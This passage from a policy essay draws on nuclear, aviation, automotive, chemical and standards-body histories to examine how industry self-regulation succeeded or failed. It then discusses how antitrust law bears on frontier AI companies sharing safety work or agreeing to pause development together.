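The plants became more reliable. In 1980 a typical American reactor shut itself down automatically about seven times in 7,000 hours of operation, or most of a year. By the 2000s a typical reactor went a whole year without an automatic shutdown. Over the same period, the industry's output rose from less than 60 percent of its full-power capacity to about 90 percent. No American power reactor has had a meltdown since Three Mile Island.

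These figures cannot show how much INPO contributed, because every operator belonged to it and there are no non-members to compare. The NRC also imposed many new requirements after the accident, operators gained experience, and companies that specialised in nuclear power later bought many of the plants. Inspections can also miss serious damage, as INPO's and the NRC's did at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving a steel lining less than a centimetre thick to hold in the pressure.

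INPO keeps its reports private so that plants will be frank with it, but this secrecy also has a drawback. GAO found that the NRC sometimes decided not to issue its own warning about a problem because INPO had already alerted the industry, which left the public with less information. The two organisations still work closely and jointly wrote NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), the country's report to other governments on its nuclear safety. Sharing the work avoids duplication, but a regulator that relies on the industry's own inspectors is less likely to notice their mistakes.

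### Airlines

In 1996, the crashes of a ValuJet plane in Florida and a TWA plane off New York killed 340 people. A White House commission called for a large reduction in fatal accidents within ten years, and in 1997 the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) brought together regulators, airlines, aircraft manufacturers and unions to achieve it. Boeing, the largest maker of airliners, took part from the start. CAST aimed to cut the US fatality rate by 80 percent by 2007, according to Wikipedia's *Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST)*.

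CAST did not begin with a list of rules. Slides on its method that ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, has published show a process with several stages:

- One team studies past accidents of a particular kind, such as planes flying into mountains, and lists what contributed to them.
- Another works out possible remedies and how airlines could introduce them.
- A third estimates how much each remedy would reduce the risk, compares that with its cost, and later checks whether it is working.

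A remedy that would have prevented five of ten past crashes for $50 million could therefore rank above one that would have prevented six for $300 million. Because the ranking includes cost and airlines help decide it, the process will tend to favour remedies they can afford. Airlines also decide whether to adopt the remedies CAST recommends.

The fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*. The FAA, itself a member of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), credits the team's work together with "new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". Some accounts, including Wikipedia's, omit those other factors.

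The causes are hard to separate even for a single measure. One of CAST's main recommendations was an alarm that compares a plane's position with a stored map and warns the pilots of high ground ahead. The FAA also required airlines to have these alarms by 2005. CAST may have improved the training that went with the alarms and persuaded airlines to fit them sooner, but nobody can say how many planes would have had them without CAST.

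Fatal crashes are also so rare that the choice of years affects the result. In February 2009, just after the period the FAA's figure covers, a Colgan Air plane crashed near Buffalo, New York, and killed 50 people. But over the next 16 years, no crash of an American passenger airliner killed more than one person. That is strong evidence of a lasting improvement, though it doesn't show who was responsible for it.

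CAST then set out to halve the remaining risk between 2010 and 2025. As accidents became rarer, it had fewer to study, so it began using reports of errors and near misses to find dangers earlier. Airline employees submit many of these reports voluntarily. In a summary of lessons from aviation, NHTSA (2016) credits such reporting with better training and maintenance. AVweb reported that CAST also planned to include helicopter operators and the military in its programmes.

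Companies can share information about a danger and still depend on someone else to remove it. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found records of more than 15,000 occasions since October 2021 when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport had been within about a mile of each other horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. Despite these warnings, the FAA had not moved the helicopter route.

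### Automatic brakes

An automatic emergency brake uses cameras or radar to detect that a car is about to hit something, and applies the brakes if the driver does not. In September 2015 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, challenged the car industry to make it standard equipment. Ten manufacturers agreed at once, including General Motors, Toyota and Ford. By March 2016, 20 had agreed, and together they had more than 99 percent of the US market.

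They promised to fit the brakes to virtually all (at least 95 percent) cars and light trucks of up to 8,500 pounds by the production year beginning in September 2022, and to heavier pickups and vans three years later. Each company would report its progress every year, IIHS and NHTSA would publish the results, and the magazine *Consumer Reports* would help monitor progress (IIHS, 2016).

The table gives the percentage of light vehicles that makers reported equipping with the brakes in each production year ending in August. The figures for 2018 and 2019 come from IIHS's *Four automakers meet automatic emergency braking commitments ahead of 2022 target* (2019), those for 2020 from IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020), and the rest from IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023).

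| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Toyota | 90 | 92 | 97 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Honda | 61 | 86 | 94 | 93 | 100 |
| Hyundai | 18 | 78 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Ford | 6 | 65 | 91 | 98 | 98 |
| General Motors | 24 | 29 | 47 | 73 | 98 |
| Fiat Chrysler (later Stellantis) | 10 | 10 | 14 | 96 | 96 |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 0 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 99 |

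Nearly all of Jaguar Land Rover's 2020 models came with automatic brakes, but its figures are zero partly because it had not confirmed that the brakes met the pledge's requirements.

General Motors, which sold more vehicles in the United States than anyone else, was among the first to sign the pledge but one of the last to fulfil it. The delay did it little harm because the pledge had no interim targets. Toyota, its closest rival in sales, had almost finished by 2018. A market leader can therefore join early and still put off most of the work.

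Several slow companies caught up quickly as the deadline approached. Stellantis went from fitting autobrake on 43 percent of its vehicles to more than 95 percent in a single year, according to IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022). That suggests the pledge mattered, since customer demand would probably have produced a steadier rise. But in November 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to write a binding rule, which gave the slow companies another reason to hurry. Safety ratings that rewarded autobrake had also given companies an incentive to fit it for years.

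On December 2, 2026, IIHS announced that the industry had reached the final goal, for vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. The heavier vehicles in that range had no separate target, so a company that made a million vehicles, 40,000 of them heavy, could leave automatic braking off every heavy one and still meet the 95 percent target. In 2023 General Motors had fitted it to only 6 percent of its heavier vehicles, yet its fleet as a whole already met the target. Stellantis, the last to finish, fitted it to all of its heavier vehicles, as did Mercedes-Benz and Nissan, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

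### Whether the brakes prevent crashes

The best evidence on the brakes comes from another joint body, the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), which carmakers and NHTSA founded in 2018 and modelled on an aviation programme. Its study *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) used data from nine manufacturers on 98 million vehicles. Researchers at MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the partnership, matched the data with police crash reports from 16 states and found 7.7 million of the vehicles in those reports.

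Nobody knew how far each car had travelled, so the researchers compared how often cars hit the car in front with how often they were hit from behind, which a car's own automatic brakes do not prevent. Suppose that cars without the brakes hit the car in front 1,000 times for every 1,000 times they are hit from behind. If cars with the brakes do so only 500 times for every 1,000, the brakes have halved the number of crashes into the car in front.

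After adjusting for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit, the researchers found a reduction of 49 percent. The reduction was 55 percent for crashes with at least a moderate injury and 42 percent for fatal or serious ones. It grew from about 46 percent in cars from 2015 to 2017 to 52 percent in those from 2021 to 2023. Brakes designed to detect pedestrians reduced crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users by only 8.5 percent.

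The study's data don't show whether drivers had switched automatic braking off, and buyers of cars with it may differ from other buyers in unrecorded ways. Still, the effect on rear-end crashes is too large and consistent to dismiss. IIHS had forecast that the pledge would prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025. That forecast also depends on how many cars would have had automatic braking without the pledge, which crash studies can't measure.

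### A promise in place of a law

In January 2016 three consumer groups asked NHTSA to require automatic brakes. One of them, Consumer Watchdog, later complained that the pledge's standards were far too weak and that companies were free to break their promises. The first complaint was fair, because a car could meet the standard by slowing by 10 mph in a 25 mph test and still hit the car ahead at 15 mph. But all 20 companies kept their promises.

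NHTSA turned the groups down a year later. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking* (2017), the agency argued that the pledge and the safety ratings would bring benefits similar to a law's, but sooner. It had estimated that the pledge would save three years. It also noted that new rules often take six to ten years to reach all new vehicles, so a rule begun in 2017 might have reached them all between 2023 and 2027.

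The law took much longer. NHTSA issued its rule in May 2024 and set a deadline of September 2029. The rule requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians by day and night. NHTSA expected it to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026). The manufacturers' trade association asked the agency to reconsider. NHTSA made some corrections and clarifications in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), but the association called the decision "disastrous" and sued in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the following month while the new administration reviewed the rule.

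On November 24, 2026, the agency proposed moving the deadline to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that in early tests of 2025 models, the brakes still struggled to avoid contact at high speed and in poor light. Perez (2026) reported in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the proposal an "unnecessary delay".

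The pledge brought basic automatic emergency braking to nearly all light vehicles six years sooner than NHTSA's rule would have, or eight if the deadline moves. But it gave the agency a reason not to start on a stronger rule in 2017. Most of the companies went well beyond the pledge's minimum, yet their trade association fought a rule that would have required much more. The joint promise worked quickly for a technology that some makers had already fitted to most of their cars, but it did not make the industry willing to accept a standard that few of its products could meet.

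### What the three cases have in common

A recent disaster helped in nuclear power and aviation, where companies had just seen how much harm one operator could do to the others. Carmakers cooperated without a disaster like Three Mile Island. Road deaths had risen by more than 7 percent in 2015, to 35,092, but people do not stop driving because someone else's car crashed. A shared disaster can therefore help bring companies together, but it isn't always necessary.

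All three industries had a regulator that could act if they did not. The NRC could close a plant, the FAA could make CAST's recommendations compulsory, and NHTSA kept the option of a rule on brakes. The regulators also did some of the joint work. NHTSA helped negotiate the pledge, the FAA sat on CAST, and the US Department of Transportation pays the full cost of PARTS, according to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*.

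Outsiders or fellow members could check the results. An inspector can count a reactor's automatic shutdowns, and IIHS can publish the percentage of cars with automatic emergency braking. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, by contrast, had no independent inspections in its early years. Checking is easier when the danger shows up in frequent small failures, as it does in all three industries, because companies can learn which precautions work without waiting for catastrophes.

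The members also competed little over the safety measures they shared. Airlines compete on fares and routes, but they rarely advertise that a rival is more likely to crash, because that would make people nervous about flying. Carmakers do advertise safety, but their pledge set only a low minimum and left them free to compete above it for better ratings. PARTS protects their secrets by giving each maker only combined, anonymous results, and for the 2025 study it required every vehicle category to include models from at least three companies.

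### How much the members had to lose

In 1979 most American nuclear plants belonged to utilities with regional monopolies. A household in Philadelphia could not switch to a power company in Ohio, so a careful utility did not lose customers to a careless one. The table below shows how much difference this makes in the earlier example of a leader and a follower. Earnings, accident risk and the $2 million cost stay the same, but a careful company no longer loses 40 percent of its business to a careless one. Results are in millions of dollars a year, with the leader's first.

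| | Follower keeps the standard | Follower cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Leader keeps the standard | 13, 3 | 7, 3 |
| Leader cuts corners | 9, 1 | 9, 3 |

The leader now needs to be only a third sure of the follower before it commits, instead of 80 percent sure. The follower no longer gains anything by cutting corners when the leader is careful, so a little embarrassment at a meeting of chief executives could be enough to stop it from doing so. State regulators also usually let utilities recover reasonable costs from their customers. If the standard costs the companies nothing, neither gains by cutting corners, whatever the other does.

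INPO's record is therefore good evidence that peer inspection can work among companies with little to gain from cheating, but much weaker evidence that it would restrain rivals racing for a market. When INPO persuaded a utility to delay starting a reactor, the utility lost money, but no competitor used the delay to take its customers.

The later history of nuclear power weakens this objection somewhat. From the late 1990s, nearly half of American reactors passed to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. INPO continued its inspections, and the plants did not become less reliable. But safety was mostly good for profits, because these companies all sold the same product at the market price, and a plant that rarely broke down had more of it to sell.

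Airlines and carmakers are closer to a market leader's situation because they do compete for customers. Their joint efforts show that competitors can share accident data and keep a common promise. However, airlines could adopt CAST's measures while still flying. Carmakers had more than six years to fit the brakes as they redesigned their models, so none had to hold back a finished car while its rivals kept selling theirs.

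The presidential commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon oil spill hoped that offshore drilling could copy INPO. *Safety is not proprietary*, a chapter of its report, called for more effective government oversight and for the industry to transform its safety culture. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* pointed out that oil had many more companies and kinds of equipment than nuclear power, which had 26 utilities at 66 sites. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* noted that companies also worried about exposing their methods.

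Frontier AI has even fewer companies than nuclear power, which should make the industry easier to inspect, but these companies guard their methods at least as closely as oil companies do. If they shared incident reports through an independent body, they would be doing roughly what airlines and carmakers already do. If an agreement required the leader to hold back a finished model for three months, the leader would give up more than any airline or carmaker did in these cases.

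## Joint bodies that did little or caused delay: chemicals, car exhaust and boiler controls

In 1955 American carmakers agreed to work together on controlling exhaust pollution, and the Justice Department later accused them of using the agreement to delay those controls. Companies could join the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme without changing much. In two other cases, makers of an established product used a standards body against a newcomer.

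### Who joined Responsible Care

The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so the large companies concluded that they could not repair their reputations alone. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers inherently unsafe.

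Responsible Care had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed actions, such as employing certain specialists, but not results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could satisfy by redesigning a factory or by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year. A board member of the trade association described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the programme's first decade.

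King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that 3,606 plants reported to the government. The plants belonged to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and counted a plant as dirty for its kind if it emitted more.

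Large companies, well-known ones and those that made mostly chemicals were more likely to be members. They had the most to lose from the industry's bad name, which supports the argument that a market leader has its own reasons to join. But companies whose plants polluted more than similar plants were also more likely to be members. King and Lenox suggest that these companies had more to learn from others and needed more protection. After an accident or in a lawsuit, a member could argue that it had followed accepted practice. Membership also made companies look alike to outsiders, which King and Lenox call a "smoke screen".

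A dirty company might join and then do little because it gains more that way. Suppose membership saves it $6 million a year by averting lawsuits and protests, the paperwork costs $1 million, and cutting pollution as the codes intend costs $4 million. The company gains $1 million if it joins and does the work, but $5 million if it joins and does only the paperwork. Now suppose inspectors expel any company they catch doing only the paperwork, and it loses that year's $6 million benefit. The company will do the work only if the chance of being caught is more than two in three, so occasional inspections would not be enough without a larger penalty.

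### Pollution and accidents

King and Lenox found that members improved more slowly than non-members, relative to other plants of the same kind. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that test depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Neither analysis showed a benefit from membership.

The industry's emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the whole period. After 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at about their old pace. Responsible Care may have helped by drawing attention to the companies outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at first, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

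A harder problem is that companies choose whether to join. If companies that struggle to cut pollution join to get help, members will compare badly with non-members even when the programme works. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining. In their example, local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Since Dow has to do that work anyway, joining costs it less, so its plant in Louisiana is more likely to be in the programme. But the pressure in New Jersey does not directly make the Louisiana plant cleaner. Such differences in the pressure on companies' other plants let the researchers compare similar plants inside and outside the programme.

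An early analysis of 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001 showed no reduction in pollution per employee from membership in the programme. Some calculations showed members' toxic air pollution per employee to be 7 to 9 percent higher than it would have been outside the programme. The final estimate, from 3,278 plants, was that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. Pollution at the average plant was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing nearly four years of progress. The method assumes that a company does not carry cleaner techniques from one plant to another. If Dow used what it learned in New Jersey to reduce pollution in Louisiana, the estimate would be less reliable.

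The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 15 percent of the accident rate implied by the first estimate. Even the smaller reduction would have saved $180 million a year.

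Responsible Care therefore had some success. An explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, so a manager has good reason to use advice on preventing one. Much of the harm from routine pollution falls on people outside the company, so the programme relied on managers' goodwill to reduce it. This suggests to a market leader that a voluntary body is most useful for precautions that members would want to take if they knew how.

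### Outside certification

In 1992 a campaign group telephoned 192 member plants and asked nine questions about their safety and environmental policies, which the programme required them to make public. Only 58 percent responded, and most of those did not answer every question. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996, but these were not audits and did not identify breaches of regulations, according to Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. When the campaigners repeated their survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were able and willing to provide the information.

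By 2002 government regulation had caught up with the programme's requirements, and some companies had begun to distance themselves from it. The association decided to require independent certification from 2005. Members had to obtain their first certificate by the end of 2007 and renew it every three years. Auditors certified a company's management practices, so a certificate did not guarantee a particular level of pollution.

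Li and colleagues studied accidents at 1,460 plants between 1995 and 2010. They compared the change in accidents at members' plants after certification began with the change at similar plants outside the programme, and found that certification had no significant effect. Even before allowing for certification, members did not have significantly fewer accidents than non-members during this period. The earlier gains may have levelled off, or the rest of the industry may have caught up.

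Certification may have done more to reduce pollution. Li and colleagues cite early results, from a team that included two of them, suggesting that members cut pollution more than non-members did once certification began. They conclude that outside checks help most where a voluntary programme is not already working. If so, a standards body's auditors should first check the precautions that cost members money and mainly protect other people.

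### How carmakers shared research on smog

In the early 1950s, scientists identified cars as a main source of smog in Los Angeles. American carmakers responded with a joint research programme run through their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association. Its members included Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and General Motors, which sold about half of all new cars in the United States.

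On July 1, 1955, the companies signed an agreement to share their patents on pollution controls. According to Judge Real (1973) in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the arrangement also required them to exchange all their technical data on these controls, and none could publish its research or offer a new device to the public unless all the others agreed. General Motors and any smaller rival could therefore keep each other's devices off the market.

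Sharing patents also gave each company less reason to find a solution first. Suppose a carmaker could develop a device for $10 million, and selling it first would be worth $15 million in sales and reputation. Working alone, the company would gain $5 million. Under the agreement, its rivals would get the device for free and could stop the company from announcing it, so it might lose the $10 million.

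A 1960 California law gave the companies another reason to hold back. It made pollution controls compulsory on new cars once state officials had approved at least two suitable devices. A carmaker that offered a working device would therefore have helped trigger the requirement for itself and its rivals. If no carmaker offered one, only outside suppliers could trigger it.

### The 1969 lawsuit

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four carmakers and their association. It accused them of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls, and in buying patents from outside inventors. The alleged conspiracy lasted from 1953 to 1969, according to The Pop History Dig.

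Some of the alleged delays concerned the crankcase, the lower part of the engine, from which unburned fuel escaped into the air. A simple valve could send the gases back into the engine. States and cities that later sued the carmakers claimed that the companies could have fitted this valve from the 1960 model year. The companies introduced it in California in 1961 and in the rest of the country in 1963. The plaintiffs also said a more complete system was possible for 1961 models, but it did not reach the whole country until 1968.

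The government also alleged that in 1964 the carmakers agreed to tell California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. That summer the state approved four devices from outside suppliers, and the carmakers then found that they could fit controls to their 1966 models. Time reported that the carmakers rejected controls developed by two outside companies, W. R. Grace and American Machine & Foundry, and adopted two systems of their own.

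The carmakers denied wrongdoing, and Chrysler warned that the charges would "inevitably inhibit" joint work on pollution. A grand jury had investigated for 18 months but brought no criminal charges. The companies settled the civil case in October 1969 without admitting anything. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California explains in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970) that states and cities wanted an admission to help them claim triple damages, but the carmakers refused to settle on those terms.

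The settlement barred the companies from sharing confidential information on emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The same court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) later relaxed some of the terms, letting carmakers do lawful research together and send joint statements to regulators. It still barred them from agreeing to delay a device or to stop individual companies from giving regulators their own views. They also had to let anyone use the patents covered by the 1955 agreement for free. The modified judgment was due to expire after five years.

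The court thus allowed companies to look for a solution together but required each to decide for itself when to use it. The later pledge on automatic brakes also left carmakers free to finish before its deadline.

### What the exhaust case proves

After the settlement, states and cities asked for an order requiring the companies to fit pollution controls to older cars at their own expense. Judge Real refused in 1973 and dismissed 34 cases. He assumed for the sake of argument that the companies had agreed to delay controls that were ready or could easily be produced. But he held that competition law exists to protect competition, and that the plaintiffs were trying to "squeeze a nuisance body into an antitrust form".

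No court decided how much delay the agreement caused. The plaintiffs before Judge Real conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay in developing controls, only in installing them. The carmakers argued that they might have made less progress without cooperation. Real called their joint efforts "less than spectacular" but noted that sharing patents was not illegal in itself.

The best evidence against the companies is the rule that none could offer a device without the others' consent. Joint research does not need such a rule. A carmaker that held back a device on its own would have risked a rival introducing one and winning praise from the public and regulators. The agreement removed that risk, which makes this the clearest case of companies joining a common effort as a way to wait. Companies in an assurance game need confidence that their rivals will be careful, but this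 agreement assured each carmaker that no rival would introduce a device before it did.

Companies outside the agreement ended some of the delay. Their devices let California challenge the carmakers' excuses for delay, even though the devices were not necessarily better than Detroit's. A market leader that wants a joint body to be credible should therefore leave other companies free to develop and sell safer products, and regulators free to test them.

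### Hydrolevel's cut-off

A steam boiler that runs low on water can overheat and explode. To prevent this, a device called a low-water cut-off stops the fuel when the water drops too far. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes a boiler safety code that was law in 46 states and most of Canada by the early 1980s. For decades, McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for cut-offs.

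In 1971 a small competitor, Hydrolevel, won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller. Hydrolevel's electronic cut-off waited briefly before stopping the fuel. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. James and colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurance company, and planned a letter asking ASME whether a cut-off with a time delay was acceptable.

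McDonnell & Miller sent the letter, and ASME's staff passed it to Hardin, who drafted a reply without consulting the full subcommittee. He warned that with a time delay there was no guarantee the water would stay above a dangerous level. A member of ASME's staff signed the reply and sent it on the society's letterhead. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople then used the reply to persuade customers that Hydrolevel's product broke the code.

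The code required the fuel to stop by the time the water fell to a certain level, so a cut-off with a short delay could comply if it was installed high enough. When Hydrolevel complained in 1972, ASME confirmed that delays were allowed but repeated a warning about them. James, who had become chairman of the subcommittee by then, helped with the wording of the reply. Hydrolevel continued to lose business and eventually failed.

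Hydrolevel sued. McDonnell & Miller's parent company and Hardin's employer settled, but ASME fought the case to the Supreme Court and lost in 1982, in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel*. ASME argued that it had not approved the scheme or gained anything from it. The court held the society responsible because James and Hardin had acted with its apparent authority, and warned that a standards body can be "rife with opportunities for anticompetitive activity".

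Two well-placed officials and one letter were enough for McDonnell & Miller, without a code change or a vote, because customers trusted ASME and could not easily judge the device themselves. The market leader's engineers understood cut-offs, which was a good reason for it to have a seat on the subcommittee, but the seat also let it help judge a competitor. ASME could have made this harder by having the full subcommittee approve each answer and barring members from handling questions about their rivals' products.

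### A vote on plastic conduit

Electricians run wires through tubes called conduit. The National Fire Protection Association writes the model electrical code that most American states and cities adopt. In 1980 it considered a proposal to approve a type of plastic conduit made by a company that Indian Head owned. Plastic conduit was easier to bend than steel and cheaper to install. One of the association's expert panels had approved the proposal, which now needed a simple majority of the members at the annual meeting.

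Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, planned its opposition with other steel companies and their sales agents. Together they recruited 230 people to join the association and vote. Allied Tube brought 155 of them, including employees from divisions that did not sell electrical products and the wife of a sales director. The steel companies spent more than $100,000 getting the recruits to the meeting, where organisers used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them how to vote.

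The proposal lost by 402 votes to 394. Without the 230 recruits, it would have passed by 394 to 172, assuming they all attended and voted against it. The association's board rejected an appeal because the steel companies had not broken any of the association's rules. Indian Head sued, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, which was tripled by law. In 1988, the Supreme Court upheld the verdict in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head*, rejecting Allied Tube's argument that its campaign had the same protection as lobbying a legislature.

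Scientists had reason to worry that plastic conduit could give off poisonous fumes if it burned in a tall building. The expert panel was better placed to weigh that danger than the people the steel companies had recruited. None of the recruits spoke at the meeting to explain why they opposed the proposal, and few had the technical documents needed to follow the discussion. The association later allowed plastic conduit in low buildings, a compromise that took account of the fumes.

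Open voting is meant to stop a few large companies from controlling a standard. Here the largest producer exploited it by bringing its own voters. Capping each industry's votes, or making new members wait before voting, would have made this harder. A small company would still struggle to match a leader that can send experts to every meeting for years.

### Why some bodies did better than others

One difference is that the federal regulator could shut a nuclear plant that ignored the industry's inspectors, while a chemical company could ignore Responsible Care's codes for years and remain a member. King and Lenox think industry programmes may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", partly because competition law limits how far rivals can punish each other.

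The carmakers, however, kept their promise on automatic brakes without formal penalties while outsiders published each company's progress. Chemical plants' emissions were also public, but Responsible Care had set no target to compare them with. A clear target and published results can sometimes replace a penalty, at least for a precaution that companies can afford.

Who controls the decisions also matters. The carmakers gave every company a veto over new devices, ASME let a company with a stake in the outcome help interpret the ASME code, and the fire association let steel companies bring in voters. In each case, companies that stood to lose from a new product could block or discredit it. Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* recommends impartial checks, pressure from government or campaigners, and a forum where members can discuss and change the rules.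 The boiler and conduit cases suggest that such a forum also needs protection from its most powerful members.

These few well-known cases may not be typical. Hydrolevel and Allied Tube are famous because their lawsuits reached the Supreme Court, while a committee that writes a good standard attracts little attention. Other companies may have blocked a rival's product without leaving enough evidence for a lawsuit. The cases therefore show how a leader can misuse a standards body, but not how often it happens.

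Researchers judged Responsible Care by a stricter test than the nuclear institute, because they could compare its members with non-members. The nuclear institute had no non-members, so they could judge it only by the change over time. By that measure, Responsible Care would look like a success too, because the industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half. If some nuclear operators had stayed outside the institute, their plants might have become safer almost as quickly as its members' plants.

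## What competition law lets rivals agree on safety

In 1969 the US government sued carmakers for jointly delaying exhaust controls, and the settlement barred them from sharing confidential information on those controls. A court later relaxed the terms to allow lawful joint research. Frontier AI companies want to share safety work, and some also want the option of slowing down together. A market leader that would rather wait can cite competition law as a reason to do neither. The law is mostly an excuse for not sharing reports and tests, but it does give companies a good reason to get legal protection before a joint pause.

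### Agreements in restraint of trade

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American law from 1890, prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". It covers only agreements, so a company that decides on its own to slow down does not break it. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. A few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or divide up customers, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without considering the companies' reasons.

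Agreements to limit output are usually illegal per se too. If all the bakeries in a town agree to bake a third less bread, the price rises much as if they had fixed it. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could see a joint pause the same way, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

One exception is a 1984 case about limits on televised college football, in which the Supreme Court used the rule of reason because a sports league cannot exist unless its members agree on some rules. The college association still lost. AI companies would struggle to make the same argument, since each can build a model without its rivals' agreement.

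Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competitive bidding, arguing that engineers who competed on price would do worse work and endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The argument for a pause also holds that competition makes companies careless. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, where the harm could be catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not customers, but companies cannot count on that.

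Safety standards are more likely to be lawful. In the plastic-conduit case, the Supreme Court recognised that a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to sell products that fail it, but said such standards can still help competition if experts write them on the merits and the process prevents bias from members who stand to gain. A test that any company can take when its product is ready is therefore much safer legally than an agreement on when anyone may sell.

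### From published methods to a joint pause

The table ranks five ways of cooperating on safety, starting with the least risky. The order is a judgment based on how courts have treated other industries.

| Form of cooperation | Main legal danger | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety methods | Very little, because each company decides alone | Leaving out future prices and release dates |
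| Sharing incident reports | Reports can reveal a rival's costs or plans | An independent body that removes commercial details |
| Common tests | Members can write a test that a rival's product will fail | Open drafting, and freedom to use stricter tests |
| Certifying auditors | Members can shut out auditors or competitors they dislike | Published criteria and a right of appeal |
| A joint pause | A court may treat it as a limit on output | A law that requires it, or an exemption |

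Market leaders worry that sharing incident reports will teach rivals their methods and make them stronger competitors, while lawyers worry that companies that know each other's plans will compete less. For example, if a report shows that a rival's next model is months from release, the leader can put off a price cut. Having independent staff filter the reports helps with both problems.

Certification becomes riskier when members agree to punish those without a certificate. A hospital can decide for itself to buy only certified models. But if the leading developers and cloud companies agreed not to deal with an uncertified developer, a court might treat that as an illegal boycott. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would mostly do the work in the middle of the table, where careful rules can keep the risk fairly low, though the body itself can be liable if an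 official uses its name against a competitor, as the Hydrolevel case showed.

### Coordinated pausing

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, two AI governance researchers, proposed a detailed plan for a joint pause. Felstead describes it as a sequence:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it.
3. The developer notifies the others, which pause work on similar models.
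4. Developers investigate the dangerous capability and look for ways to contain it.
5. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds that the developers defined earlier.

Suppose the leader finds in March that its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The follower planned to release a similar model in May. Under the plan, both stop until September. The public avoids a serious danger, but the leader also keeps its lead, and both companies can keep charging for their older models all summer. A customer who sued would point to these benefits to the companies.

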